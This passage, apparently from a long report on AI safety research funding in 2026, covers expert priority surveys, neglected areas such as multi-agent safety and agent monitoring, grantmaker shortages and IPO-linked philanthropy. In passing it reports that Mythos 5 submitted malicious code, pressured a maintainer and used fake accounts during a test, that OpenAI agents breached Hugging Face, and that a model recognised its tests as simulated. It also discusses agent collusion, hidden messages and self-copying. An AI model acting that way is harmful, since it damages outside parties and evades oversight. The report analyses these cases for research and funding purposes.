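| Agents that keep learning and pursue goals | 3.67 (9) | 3.56 (9) | 13.04 | 46 |
| Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3.75 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 12.19 | 51 |

These scores are based on very few people's opinions. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas because too few people had rated them, and 62 of the remaining 76 had between three and nine raters for importance. The top area, forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow, scored 21.25, but its perfect 5 for importance came from three people. If one of the seven people who rated the importance of multi-agent security had given it a 3 instead of a 5, that area would have fallen from eighth place to 14th.

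All six areas in the multi-agent category finished in the top 18, but no more than seven people rated any of them. Because respondents chose whole categories, these were probably mostly the same people, so the six results are closer to one piece of evidence than to six independent ones.

The choice of experts may also have pushed the scores up. O'Brien and colleagues found most of their invitees through papers that exemplified each area, and people who study collusion between agents are unlikely to call it unimportant. The replies were anonymous, so nobody could check how much this affected the scores. Specialists in other subjects had the same reason to favor their own areas, though, and some still gave lower scores. The ten who rated the use of AI feedback to train other AI gave it only 8.68.

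The result for monitoring is a little firmer, because nine people rated it and it was among the five areas with the most agreement. Respondents thought monitoring would benefit greatly from more money, but warned that it resembles surveillance and said funders should favour systems outside direct government control.

The wording of the importance question favours research on large single harms over research on small, common ones. An area that could prevent human extinction and one that could prevent a $20 billion loss can both score 5. Small harms count for little even when they are common, because a single stolen card number falls far below $10 billion. This may partly explain why prompt injection ranked only 51st. The survey also closed before many of today's agents were on sale, and its respondents might rate prompt injection higher now.

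Most importantly, the survey didn't measure how much money each area was receiving, but its summary describes some of the top areas as "undercapitalized relative to risk". Part of the support is that five of the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous abilities wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. Those comments deserve some weight, but researchers in almost any field would welcome more money.

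The tractability question indirectly captures neglectedness, because an extra $10 million should achieve less in a field that already has $500 million. Respondents who knew a field was well funded should therefore have given it a lower score. Few researchers know their field's total budget, so the scores probably reflect existing funding only weakly. A funder who multiplied the scores by a separate measure of neglectedness would still partly double-count existing funding.

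The 29 dropped areas include all four under accountability: auditing, tracing AI outputs to their source, automatic checks of legal compliance, and preventing the concentration of power. The gaps reflect who answered the survey, so the survey can't show whether accountability is neglected. Every area in fairness, ethics and privacy also dropped out, even though fairness in AI has a large academic literature.

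### Security work that needs more than $10 million

Six security areas scored at least 4 for importance but well below that for tractability. The widest gap was in access control and the hardening of interfaces, meaning limits on who and what can reach a model, which scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. The others were:

- securing the supply chain of hardware and software (4.57 and 3.00)
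- stopping a model from copying itself to outside computers (4.00 and 2.75)
- protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the keys that guard them (4.50 and 3.25)
- isolating models and their computations in secure hardware (4.57 and 3.43)
- detecting altered models or poisoned data (4.00 and 3.00)

Several of these matter a great deal for agents. In the July 2026 test, Mythos 5 attacked a software supply chain by submitting malicious code to an open-source project.

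More funding could still help with a problem that has a low tractability score here. The question was about $10 million over two years, so a respondent who thought a problem would take $100 million and five years should have disagreed with the statement. O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated programmes of two to five years for this kind of work, and think governments are better placed than foundations to pay for them.

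Some security research may not be neglected. Model weights can be worth billions of dollars, so developers have a strong reason to pay for protecting them from theft. The case for outside funding is better for the software supply chain, where thousands of companies rely on code that volunteers maintain and each would prefer that another company paid to check it.

### Who works on what

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers on safe AI development into 11 approaches. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Fifty were about improving human feedback or understanding how models work inside. None were about multi-agent safety or control, which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it is working against its developer.

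The count of zero for multi-agent safety was partly due to the search method. To be counted, a paper had to appear on a company's website, or have a first author at the company and a safety keyword in its title. Google DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of tests of how groups of agents cooperate, met neither condition. Google DeepMind also had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, though it didn't call this safety research. The search missed papers in other areas too. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy estimated that the data left out about half of Google DeepMind's work in that field.

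Delaney and colleagues also considered whether reputation, regulation, or the prospect of more useful products would motivate a company to work on each approach. They expected three approaches to progress slowly without outside money. These were multi-agent safety, the study of models that researchers have deliberately built to misbehave, and "safety by design", the search for kinds of AI that are safer from the start.

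Such a count can quickly go out of date, as it did for control. Within about 18 months of that count of zero, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* listed 22 papers and posts on control for a single year, from companies, universities and non-profits. In 2026, Redwood Research received the grant of more than $70 million described earlier. Control may need even more money, but it is hard to keep calling it neglected.

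The same review estimates how many people worked full time on each line of research in 2025: more than 500 on the everyday work of training models to behave well, more than 100 on testing their capabilities, 10 to 15 on tools to align multiple AIs, and about 10 on the theory of aligning multiple AIs. Several people, including Lewis Hammond, Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld, appear on both multi-agent lists. Together, those two lists therefore cover between about 10 people, if they overlap almost completely, and 25, if they barely overlap. This range is consistent with the 2025 headcount described earlier, which found 11 people in two specialist groups.

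These numbers are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and left out policy, standards and security products. A reader from AE Studio, whose research the review covers, found that the company's entry gave invented titles for three outputs and cited a critique that didn't exist. But errors of this kind would have to be very large to account for the difference between 25 people and 100.

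Conference papers also concentrate on other areas. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that the most common safety topic was "information hazards", which includes models leaking private data. A chatbot can leak data when answering a single question, and researchers can study this without an agent or a second company.

In June 2026 Google DeepMind and its partners asked for proposals in four areas: the science of agent networks, oversight and control of agents in use, infrastructure such as identity systems, and sandboxes and testbeds. Two months later the Australian government published a report by the non-profit Gradient Institute. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes gaps ranging from multi-agent evaluation to standards for agent identity. The call for proposals and the report point to much the same candidates for the most neglected area.

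### Agents with different owners

The Australian report sorts groups of agents by who can govern them. If one organisation runs every agent, it can change or stop any of them. If several organisations put agents into a shared marketplace, they can agree on common rules, but each can stop only its own. On the open internet, agents interact with unfamiliar agents and nobody is in charge. Measures that work in one setting may be unavailable in another.

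Suppose three suppliers use agents to bid for a hospital's orders of surgical gloves. Each agent learns that the others match its price cuts, so it stops cutting. The hospital overpays, although no supplier told its agent to collude and each company's records look normal. To find the problem, someone would have to see all three sets of records at once.

Delaney and colleagues cite two precedents involving much simpler software. Algorithms that set fuel prices have apparently colluded, and interactions between trading algorithms contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, which briefly took about a trillion dollars off the stock market. The Australian report adds risks more specific to modern agents, such as hidden messages between them and activity that grows too fast for human overseers to follow.

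This may not be urgent. Prices recovered quickly after the flash crash, and agents built on language models don't seem to have caused anything comparable. The Australian report acknowledges gaps in the evidence on how groups of agents fail. The argument for starting early is that companies are connecting their agents now, and a marketplace's rules are easier to change before thousands of companies depend on it.

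Existing work on multi-agent safety leans towards game theory, simulations and surveys of possible risks. The field attracts little money partly because blame is hard to assign. When a failure comes from the way several agents interact, rather than from a single agent, each developer can blame the others, so none of them faces much reputational or regulatory pressure. Delaney and colleagues do identify one incentive for companies to address these failures, which is that customers will want agents that cooperate well. That should lead companies to fix failures that annoy both sides of a deal, but it won't help a hospital whose suppliers' agents collude, because the suppliers profit from the collusion.

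The main sign of growth in 2026 is the June funding call. If its full $10 million pays for two years of work, and a researcher costs $200,000 a year including overheads, it would support 25 people. That could at least double the number of specialists in the subject. But the funders hadn't named any winners by 1 November, and even a field of 50 people would be half the size of capability testing in 2025. The area is still neglected, though less so than at the start of the year.

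### Monitoring agents in use

Monitoring covers two tasks with very different funding prospects. Companies want to know what their own agents are doing so they can stop costly mistakes. Researchers and regulators want to know how agents behave in general, how often they cause harm, and whether fixes work outside the laboratory.

Companies have good reason to pay for the first task, as the earlier examples of Anthropic and Nvidia show, and foundations support related research through their grants for control. This part of the area is no longer neglected, though it came fourth in the IAPS survey and may well deserve more work.

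Knowledge about agents in general is much scarcer. Silva found that fewer than 1 per cent of safety papers used evidence from deployed systems. Money alone can't produce this evidence, because the companies hold the records. A university given $5 million by a foundation to study failures in ordinary use might have no data to work with. Strauss and colleagues think that giving outsiders access will probably require legal protection for the companies that provide it.

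Another neglected technical problem is repairing agents that have learned something harmful. If the operator of the travel-booking agent described earlier finds and deletes its false note about bank transfers, the agent may already have written a payment routine based on the note or shared the note with an agent at another company. Chen and colleagues found plenty of research on keeping bad information out and blocking its immediate effects, but very little on removing everything that came from it or on retesting the agent after it has continued learning.

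They suggest this may be partly because it is harder to prove that a repair works than that an attack does. A researcher can prove an attack by making it succeed once, but proving a repair requires checking all the places where the bad information might come back, perhaps over months. An attack project makes a neat paper, while a repair project could run longer than a two-year grant.

Groups of agents are even harder to monitor because each company sees only its own side of an exchange, and a request that looks innocent on one side may be part of an attack visible only from both. The June call covers research on ways to monitor whole populations of agents and limit the harm they do together. The UK's planned £40 million National Agentic Security Unit could also help if it publishes what it learns from incidents, although some respondents to the IAPS survey would be uneasy about a government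 unit in this role. Research on agents in ordinary use remains neglected for now, and the planned unit is most likely to change that.

### Identity and accountability

An identity system shows whose agent someone is dealing with. The June call adds two related needs: reputation, a record of how an agent has behaved, and commitment, a way for an agent to make promises that others can rely on. Accountability is the wider question of who has to answer for any damage.

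If Mythos 5's messages had carried a signature, the maintainer it pressured in July could have traced them to the UK AI Security Institute and asked it to stop the run. But an agent that sets up fake accounts is unlikely to sign its messages. Signatures help against deception only if websites treat unsigned visitors with suspicion, which would also burden people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Researchers would need to work out how to identify agents without forcing humans to identify themselves.

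The academic literature on governing agents is small. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, searched for work published between 2020 and 2025 and found more than 3,000 results. After they removed papers on other kinds of AI and on physical machines such as drones, 54 remained, and 21 of those had passed peer review. Nearly all of the 21 are conceptual papers, legal analyses or technical proposals. Raji and Bashir label only one as empirical, a study of what practitioners think about governing agents in business processes.

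This count understates the research because much work on agents appears only as preprints and reports. Raji and Bashir's search terms would also have missed a paper on digital signatures that never mentioned governance. Still, if identity for agents were a mature subject, there would probably be more than a handful of tests of whether it works.

Research on identifying agents gets little money partly because of a coordination problem. Signing an agent's requests is useless until websites check the signatures, and websites have little reason to check until most agents sign. That may be why only one of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* signed its requests. The subject also falls between law, computer security and AI research, so reviewers in each field may think it belongs to another. Some companies would lose from better identification because websites might block their agents.

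Governments began to pay attention in 2026. In January Singapore released what Raji and Bashir believe was the only formal framework for governing agents at the time, and in August the Australian report named identity standards as a gap. Both are guidance without a large research budget. Banks and card companies have a commercial reason to develop identity checks for agents that make payments, so this work may not need donors for long. Nobody has the same motive to work out how a volunteer could claim compensation from the owner of an agent, or whether a record of past behaviour would make agents behave better. Accountability research is probably neglected, but the evidence is weaker than for multi-agent safety because nobody seems to have counted the people who work on it.

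### Shared test environments

A test environment is a simulation where agents can act without hurting anyone. For a single agent, it might be a copy of an office computer. For groups of agents, the suggestions in the June call are virtual marketplaces, simulated ecosystems, and workflows that cross several organisations.

The July test showed what can go wrong when agents are tested on the real internet. A convincing copy of the internet, with simulated websites and maintainers, could have provided much of the realism without harming anyone.

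Simulations are hard to make realistic, however, as GPT-6 Astra's suspicions in the later ones showed. Simulations with groups of agents have more details that could reveal they aren't real. A simulated marketplace, for example, needs buyers and sellers with believable histories, and prices that respond sensibly to what the agents do.

Testing single agents is well supported. At least 100 people work on capability testing, government institutes and company teams also test agents, and Coefficient Giving spent $25 million on benchmarks. Environments for testing many agents together are much rarer. Melting Pot is an early example, but its first version dates from 2021, before language-model agents were common, and it tests tendencies such as cooperation rather than, say, fraud between companies. Google DeepMind says that most safety evaluations still test models in isolation.

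A shared environment is a typical public good. One research group would have to build it and keep it running, while dozens of others used it to write papers. Universities reward new findings more than maintenance. A company could build a marketplace for its own agents, but it would have little reason to include its competitors' agents or to let outsiders see the results.

Despite this, it may be the easiest of these gaps to fill. O'Brien and colleagues list multi-agent testbeds among the projects funders should support within two years and for less than $10 million. Partnership on AI recommends that policymakers start with testbeds and with sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. Testbeds also don't require access to companies' private records, and lack of that access holds back the study of agents in ordinary use.

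The June call lists sandboxes and testbeds first among its priorities, and an award of up to $1 million could pay for a useful early version. Shared environments for many agents remain neglected until such projects deliver something that other groups can use. Much of the cost will come after the one- or two-year grants run out, because somebody will have to keep rebuilding the environments. Developers release new models every few weeks, and later agents may recognize a simulated marketplace that the agents of 2026 took for a real one.

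## Is money still what holds the research back?

Money is probably no longer the main constraint on most agent safety research. By late 2026, the largest funders had more money than their staff could carefully give away, and few organisations were ready to spend it well. Some researchers still lack funding, and some need things that a grant can't buy, such as a company's records of what its agents did. Much of the money comes from people and foundations with stakes in AI companies, so it could shrink quickly, and critics question how independent the research is.

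### Too few people to give the money away

A funder's grantmaking capacity is the number of grants its staff can find, assess and manage. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who moved to the Astralis Foundation, estimated in March 2026 that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide did this work full time for AI safety. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. A looser definition that includes managers and advisers gives 70 to 90. If the narrower count is right, each grantmaker is responsible, on average, for $31 million to $62 million of the $1.85 billion foundations expect to give in 2026.

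Besides reading applications, grantmakers call applicants' former colleagues, look for people to run projects that nobody has proposed, and advise groups they already fund. For instance, according to 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Hazell suggested that IAPS start a fellowship in practical policy skills. IAPS had considered this before, but Hazell's advice and a grant from Coefficient persuaded it to go ahead.

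Coefficient's grantmakers and other major funders told 80,000 Hours that a lack of staff limits how much they give, and 80,000 Hours warns that much of the new money might take years to spend. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, expects a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hires one fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. At those rates, giving away an extra $1 billion a year would take between 10 and 33 more grantmakers. Finding them is hard because the job has no standard training and funders are slow to trust newcomers with millions of dollars.

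Delays can also stop a project. Coefficient once gave seed funding to two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and Catherine Brewer of Coefficient thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if the funder had moved more slowly.

Most of these sources have an interest in the conclusion. The guide encourages people to become grantmakers, Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and the guide's author used to work at Coefficient. Coefficient is also on track to commit nearly three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025, which shows that grantmaking capacity can expand.

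It managed this partly by making very large grants, such as the $230 million for Resolution and Redwood Research. If a grantmaker needs 100 hours to investigate each applicant, giving $20 million to one organisation takes 100 hours, but dividing it into grants of $300,000 takes about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of one person's work. A short-staffed funder will therefore tend to favour big, familiar organisations. This disadvantages multi-agent safety, which had at most about 25 specialists in 2025 and few organisations that could use $20 million.

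FAR.AI, a research non-profit, has the same problem on a smaller scale. It runs a grant programme with $12 million from Coefficient, but its page *Grantmaking* says it considers only researchers nominated by experts because it has so little capacity to evaluate proposals. A good researcher unknown to those experts can't get this money, however much is left.

### Paying people to start organisations

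In September 2026, Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found technical AI safety organisations and the infrastructure around them. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to build an organisation, and more for exceptional teams with a strong record, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. At $200,000 a year each, $20 million would pay for 50 researchers for two years.

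The programme borrows its stages from venture capital, where investors often give founders a small amount to test an idea before funding a whole company. Coefficient hopes to produce safety organisations in much the same way. If this works, grantmakers will have more organisations to which they can make large grants.

MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, is a precedent, though it took years to grow. It began as a side project with five fellows and no full-time staff, and Coefficient made its first grant to the programme, $250,000, in 2019. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, cites MATS because it went well, so the example doesn't show how often such grants succeed.

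New organisations also need staff. If ten Tailwind founders each hired 50 researchers, they would need 500 people, but the 2025 headcount found only about 600 technical safety researchers worldwide. Hiring from existing groups would add organisations without adding much research. Founders could instead recruit from other fields. The Fields Medallist Jacob Tsimerman is founding a Mathematical AI Safety Institute that hopes to employ 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and 30 to 100 by that September. It is too early to know how much mathematicians can contribute to practical problems such as monitoring agents.

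Others doubt that the field can grow fast enough to use the money. Asterisk, the magazine that published *What should we do about all this AI money?*, hosted a debate in July between Berger and the political theorist Rob Reich. Beforehand, it asked whether anyone could find enough talented people to run new projects, and whether philanthropists were too obsessed with finding them. Leicht describes a similar shortage in AI policy in *The Flood*, where only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington can use the coming donations. Leicht fears that donors will either give these groups too much, which would provoke a political backlash, or give nothing. Research groups are less likely to provoke a backlash, but one whose budget triples in a year can still hire badly.

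### Who still goes without money

Some evidence suggests that good applicants can't get funding. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) describes three rounds of recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2021 Zvi struggled to find worthy applications, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support. In November 2025, the newsletter of Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient) featured a post by two of the organization's leaders on why AI safety needed more philanthropic funding.

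Both statements were made before the growth of 2026, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended far more in grants than it had forecast. Zvi also did not have time to investigate every promising application seriously, so the fund was short of evaluators as well as money.

Other statements from the same period suggest that application quality and staffing were already tighter limits than money. Through *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million in 2025, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. It warned that it might have to pause applications to a separate programme if it lacked the staff to evaluate them.

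Rejection rates don't show whether a lack of money is holding the research back. The Corrigibility Research Fund turned away more than 90 applicants, whose proposals may have included 50 excellent projects or none. Hazell recalls that Coefficient sometimes rejected or delayed plausibly good proposals mainly because nobody had time to assess them. To an applicant, this looks the same as a shortage of money. Funders could clear this up by publishing how many more projects they would have supported with twice the budget, and how many with twice the staff.

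Astral Codex Ten says that billionaires already fund most of the obvious causes in AI safety, but that some partisan organisations and political candidates can't accept certain kinds of institutional money and depend on small donors. That is a reason for individuals to give to politics, but it has little to do with research.

The clearest shortage of money is in China, where independent AI safety work has "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. Graduates who care about the subject have few paid options outside an underfunded PhD. But Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, and one or two of them could fund a sizeable field. ChinaTalk blames Chinese charity rules, which put charities under Communist Party leadership and make independent organisations hard to fund, and a larger budget at Coefficient wouldn't change those rules.

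### What a grant can't buy

Researchers outside the AI companies often lack computing power, access to the most capable models, or data on how people use agents. Donors can help most with computing power. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 of credits to researchers who work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Nvidia has pledged far more computing to British researchers, and a foundation could pay researchers' cloud computing bills.

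Researchers who rely on foundations still can't afford the largest experiments. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was almost five times what all foundations expect to give to AI safety in the whole year. In Gan's model, a lab can give safety more computing only by taking it from customers or capability research, and outside donors don't control how the lab divides it.

Money helps less with access to models. Anyone can pay to use a released version of Claude or ChatGPT, but that doesn't let them study how it works internally or test the next version before release. METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable models, gets access to unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies choose to give it. According to the blog post *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, METR acknowledges that no law requires companies to give outsiders the access they need for safety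 tests.

Data on agents in ordinary use is harder still to get, because the companies hold the records. A foundation could obtain some of it for $1 million by paying 2,000 volunteers $500 each to share a year of their own agents' activity. The volunteers wouldn't be typical users, though, and their records might not show what happened to strangers their agents dealt with. For complete data, researchers need the companies' cooperation or a law that compels it.

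More money helps only partly with staffing, because higher salaries can attract skilled people but training takes time. Berger told Semafor's Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Berger sees a role for philanthropy in building expertise that regulators can later hire.

### The projected $40 billion a year

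In the same interview, Berger predicted that if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public, their wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The estimate builds on work by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expected the listings to create about $370 billion of charitable assets. Spending 10 per cent of that each year would come to $37 billion. Berger compared the yearly amount to four or five Gates Foundations, though it is less than a tenth of all American giving.

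The forecast of $37 billion a year covers every cause, not just AI safety. Charities that work on global poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for the money. If 5 per cent went to AI safety, the field would get $1.85 billion a year, as much as all foundations expect to give it in 2026. At 1 per cent, it would get $370 million. Berger told Smith that Coefficient has "basically no idea" how much it will receive, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will make their own choices.

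Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026, after raising more than $107 billion from share sales at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut* reports that OpenAI doesn't plan to list before 2027.

Almost all of the $107 billion belongs to Anthropic, so the philanthropic money has to come from shares that founders, staff and charitable funds own. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and it matches shares that employees donate. But the founders' pledges are voluntary and can be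 withdrawn, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

The money will also take time to arrive. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. After that, they may put them into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose the recipients later. According to an August commentary in Fortune (2026), "later" can mean 12 months, 12 years or never. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund company Daffy, told KSL that people in AI are already giving and will move faster than earlier donors. Nash has a product to sell, but he could be right, because people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have a reason not to wait.

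### What a fall in AI shares would do

Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and the other frontier developers are to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. Chen collected comments from about five people who knew the field. One reported Claude's estimate of 10 per cent, but would personally have guessed higher. The forecast is very informal, but even a 10 per cent chance would be worth preparing for.

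A crash of that size would cut the founders' $112 billion pledge to about $22 billion. It would also hurt existing funders. Chen names the OpenAI Foundation and suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also depend heavily on AI. Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund should together supply about 71 per cent of foundation giving to AI safety in 2026. If Chen is right, most of the field's money depends at least partly on the value of AI companies.

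Suppose a donor has $10 billion, keeps 60 per cent of it in AI shares, and gives away 5 per cent of the total, or $500 million, each year. If the AI shares lose 80 per cent of their value, the fortune falls to $5.2 billion and annual giving to $260 million. Ordinary diversification may not protect the rest, because about 44 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, depends on how well AI does, according to CNA's *Anthropic's record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026).

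Researchers wouldn't feel the whole loss immediately, because many grants run for two or three years. It would most hurt new organisations that had hired quickly and needed a second grant just as donors became poorer. Effective altruism, the movement Coefficient grew out of, was badly hurt by a similar loss in 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX wiped out the fortune of the donor Sam Bankman-Fried.

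One of Chen's commenters suggested that losing the money might not matter, because funding would be worth much less if AI companies crashed. This makes sense if they crash because progress has stalled and the most dangerous systems are further away. It makes less sense for agents already in use, which could still leak data or buy the wrong ticket. The companies' valuations could also fall for reasons unrelated to progress, such as higher interest rates or, as Chen imagines, a government that shuts down Anthropic in favour of a rival. Safety budgets would then shrink while agents kept improving.

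Nothing close to that had happened by late November. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and on the first day they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. On 24 November they closed at $81.91, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. That was 27 per cent below the opening price but only 1 per cent below the offer price, so the founders' pledge was still worth about $110 billion. Facebook's shares also fell below their offer price within days of listing, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* cautions that an early fall does not necessarily predict later performance.

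Prospective investors' estimates of Anthropic's value had already moved much further, from up to $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion about a month later, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A charity that had based its 2027 budget on the October figure would have had to cut that budget by more than a third before anyone had sold a share.

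### Who investigated the Hugging Face breach?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company brought in outside organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse the breach. On 26 August they published a 91-page report, the first independent investigation, according to The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*.

Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025, which may be included in Coefficient's later two-year total for Redwood. Berger told Smith that infrastructure like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. The grant did what donors hope for, because when a serious incident happened, a group outside the company had the skills to study it.

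The arrangement also creates conflicts of interest. OpenAI chose the investigators, and groups like these need companies' goodwill to get future access, which could make them too gentle. Redwood's main funder, Coefficient, has ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's biggest rival. Coefficient's main donor, Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, according to a spokesperson cited by KSL. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

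These ties could make an investigator too harsh on OpenAI, since a damning report might send customers to Anthropic. But such a report might also frighten investors away from AI companies in general and reduce what Anthropic's shareholders can give. Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation" and says it doesn't have the same personal stake in the rivalry.

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper hostile to effective altruism, goes further, treating the investigation as part of a coordinated campaign to slow AI development. It says the report gave technical backing to an open letter in which 1,300 AI company employees asked the government for a slowdown. But the employees signed it on 28 July, four weeks before the report came out. The personal and financial connections the newspaper lists are a good reason to check the findings carefully, but they aren't evidence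 that the findings are wrong. Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, also disclosed it and had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI.

Critics attack the effective altruism network from opposite directions. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. David Sacks accuses organisations linked to it of pushing for tougher regulation, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Criticism from both sides doesn't show that a researcher is impartial. Both complaints would be weaker if safety research had a wider range of funders.

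METR's case shows both the benefit and the limit of having a wider range of funders. Its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but METR has since sought other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, so that it doesn't depend on any one source. Its work with Redwood therefore made the investigation less dependent on Coefficient, but both groups still depended on OpenAI for access.

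Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. This applies more to the money expected from 2027 onward than to Coefficient's grant for Redwood's work, which came a year before Anthropic listed. But if Anthropic employees become the field's main donors, the people who pay for investigations of Anthropic will often own its shares.

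Public money would avoid that conflict of interest, but it can create others. For example, after Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in the July test, the UK AI Security Institute published the incident report itself, even though it had set up the test and made some of the mistakes.
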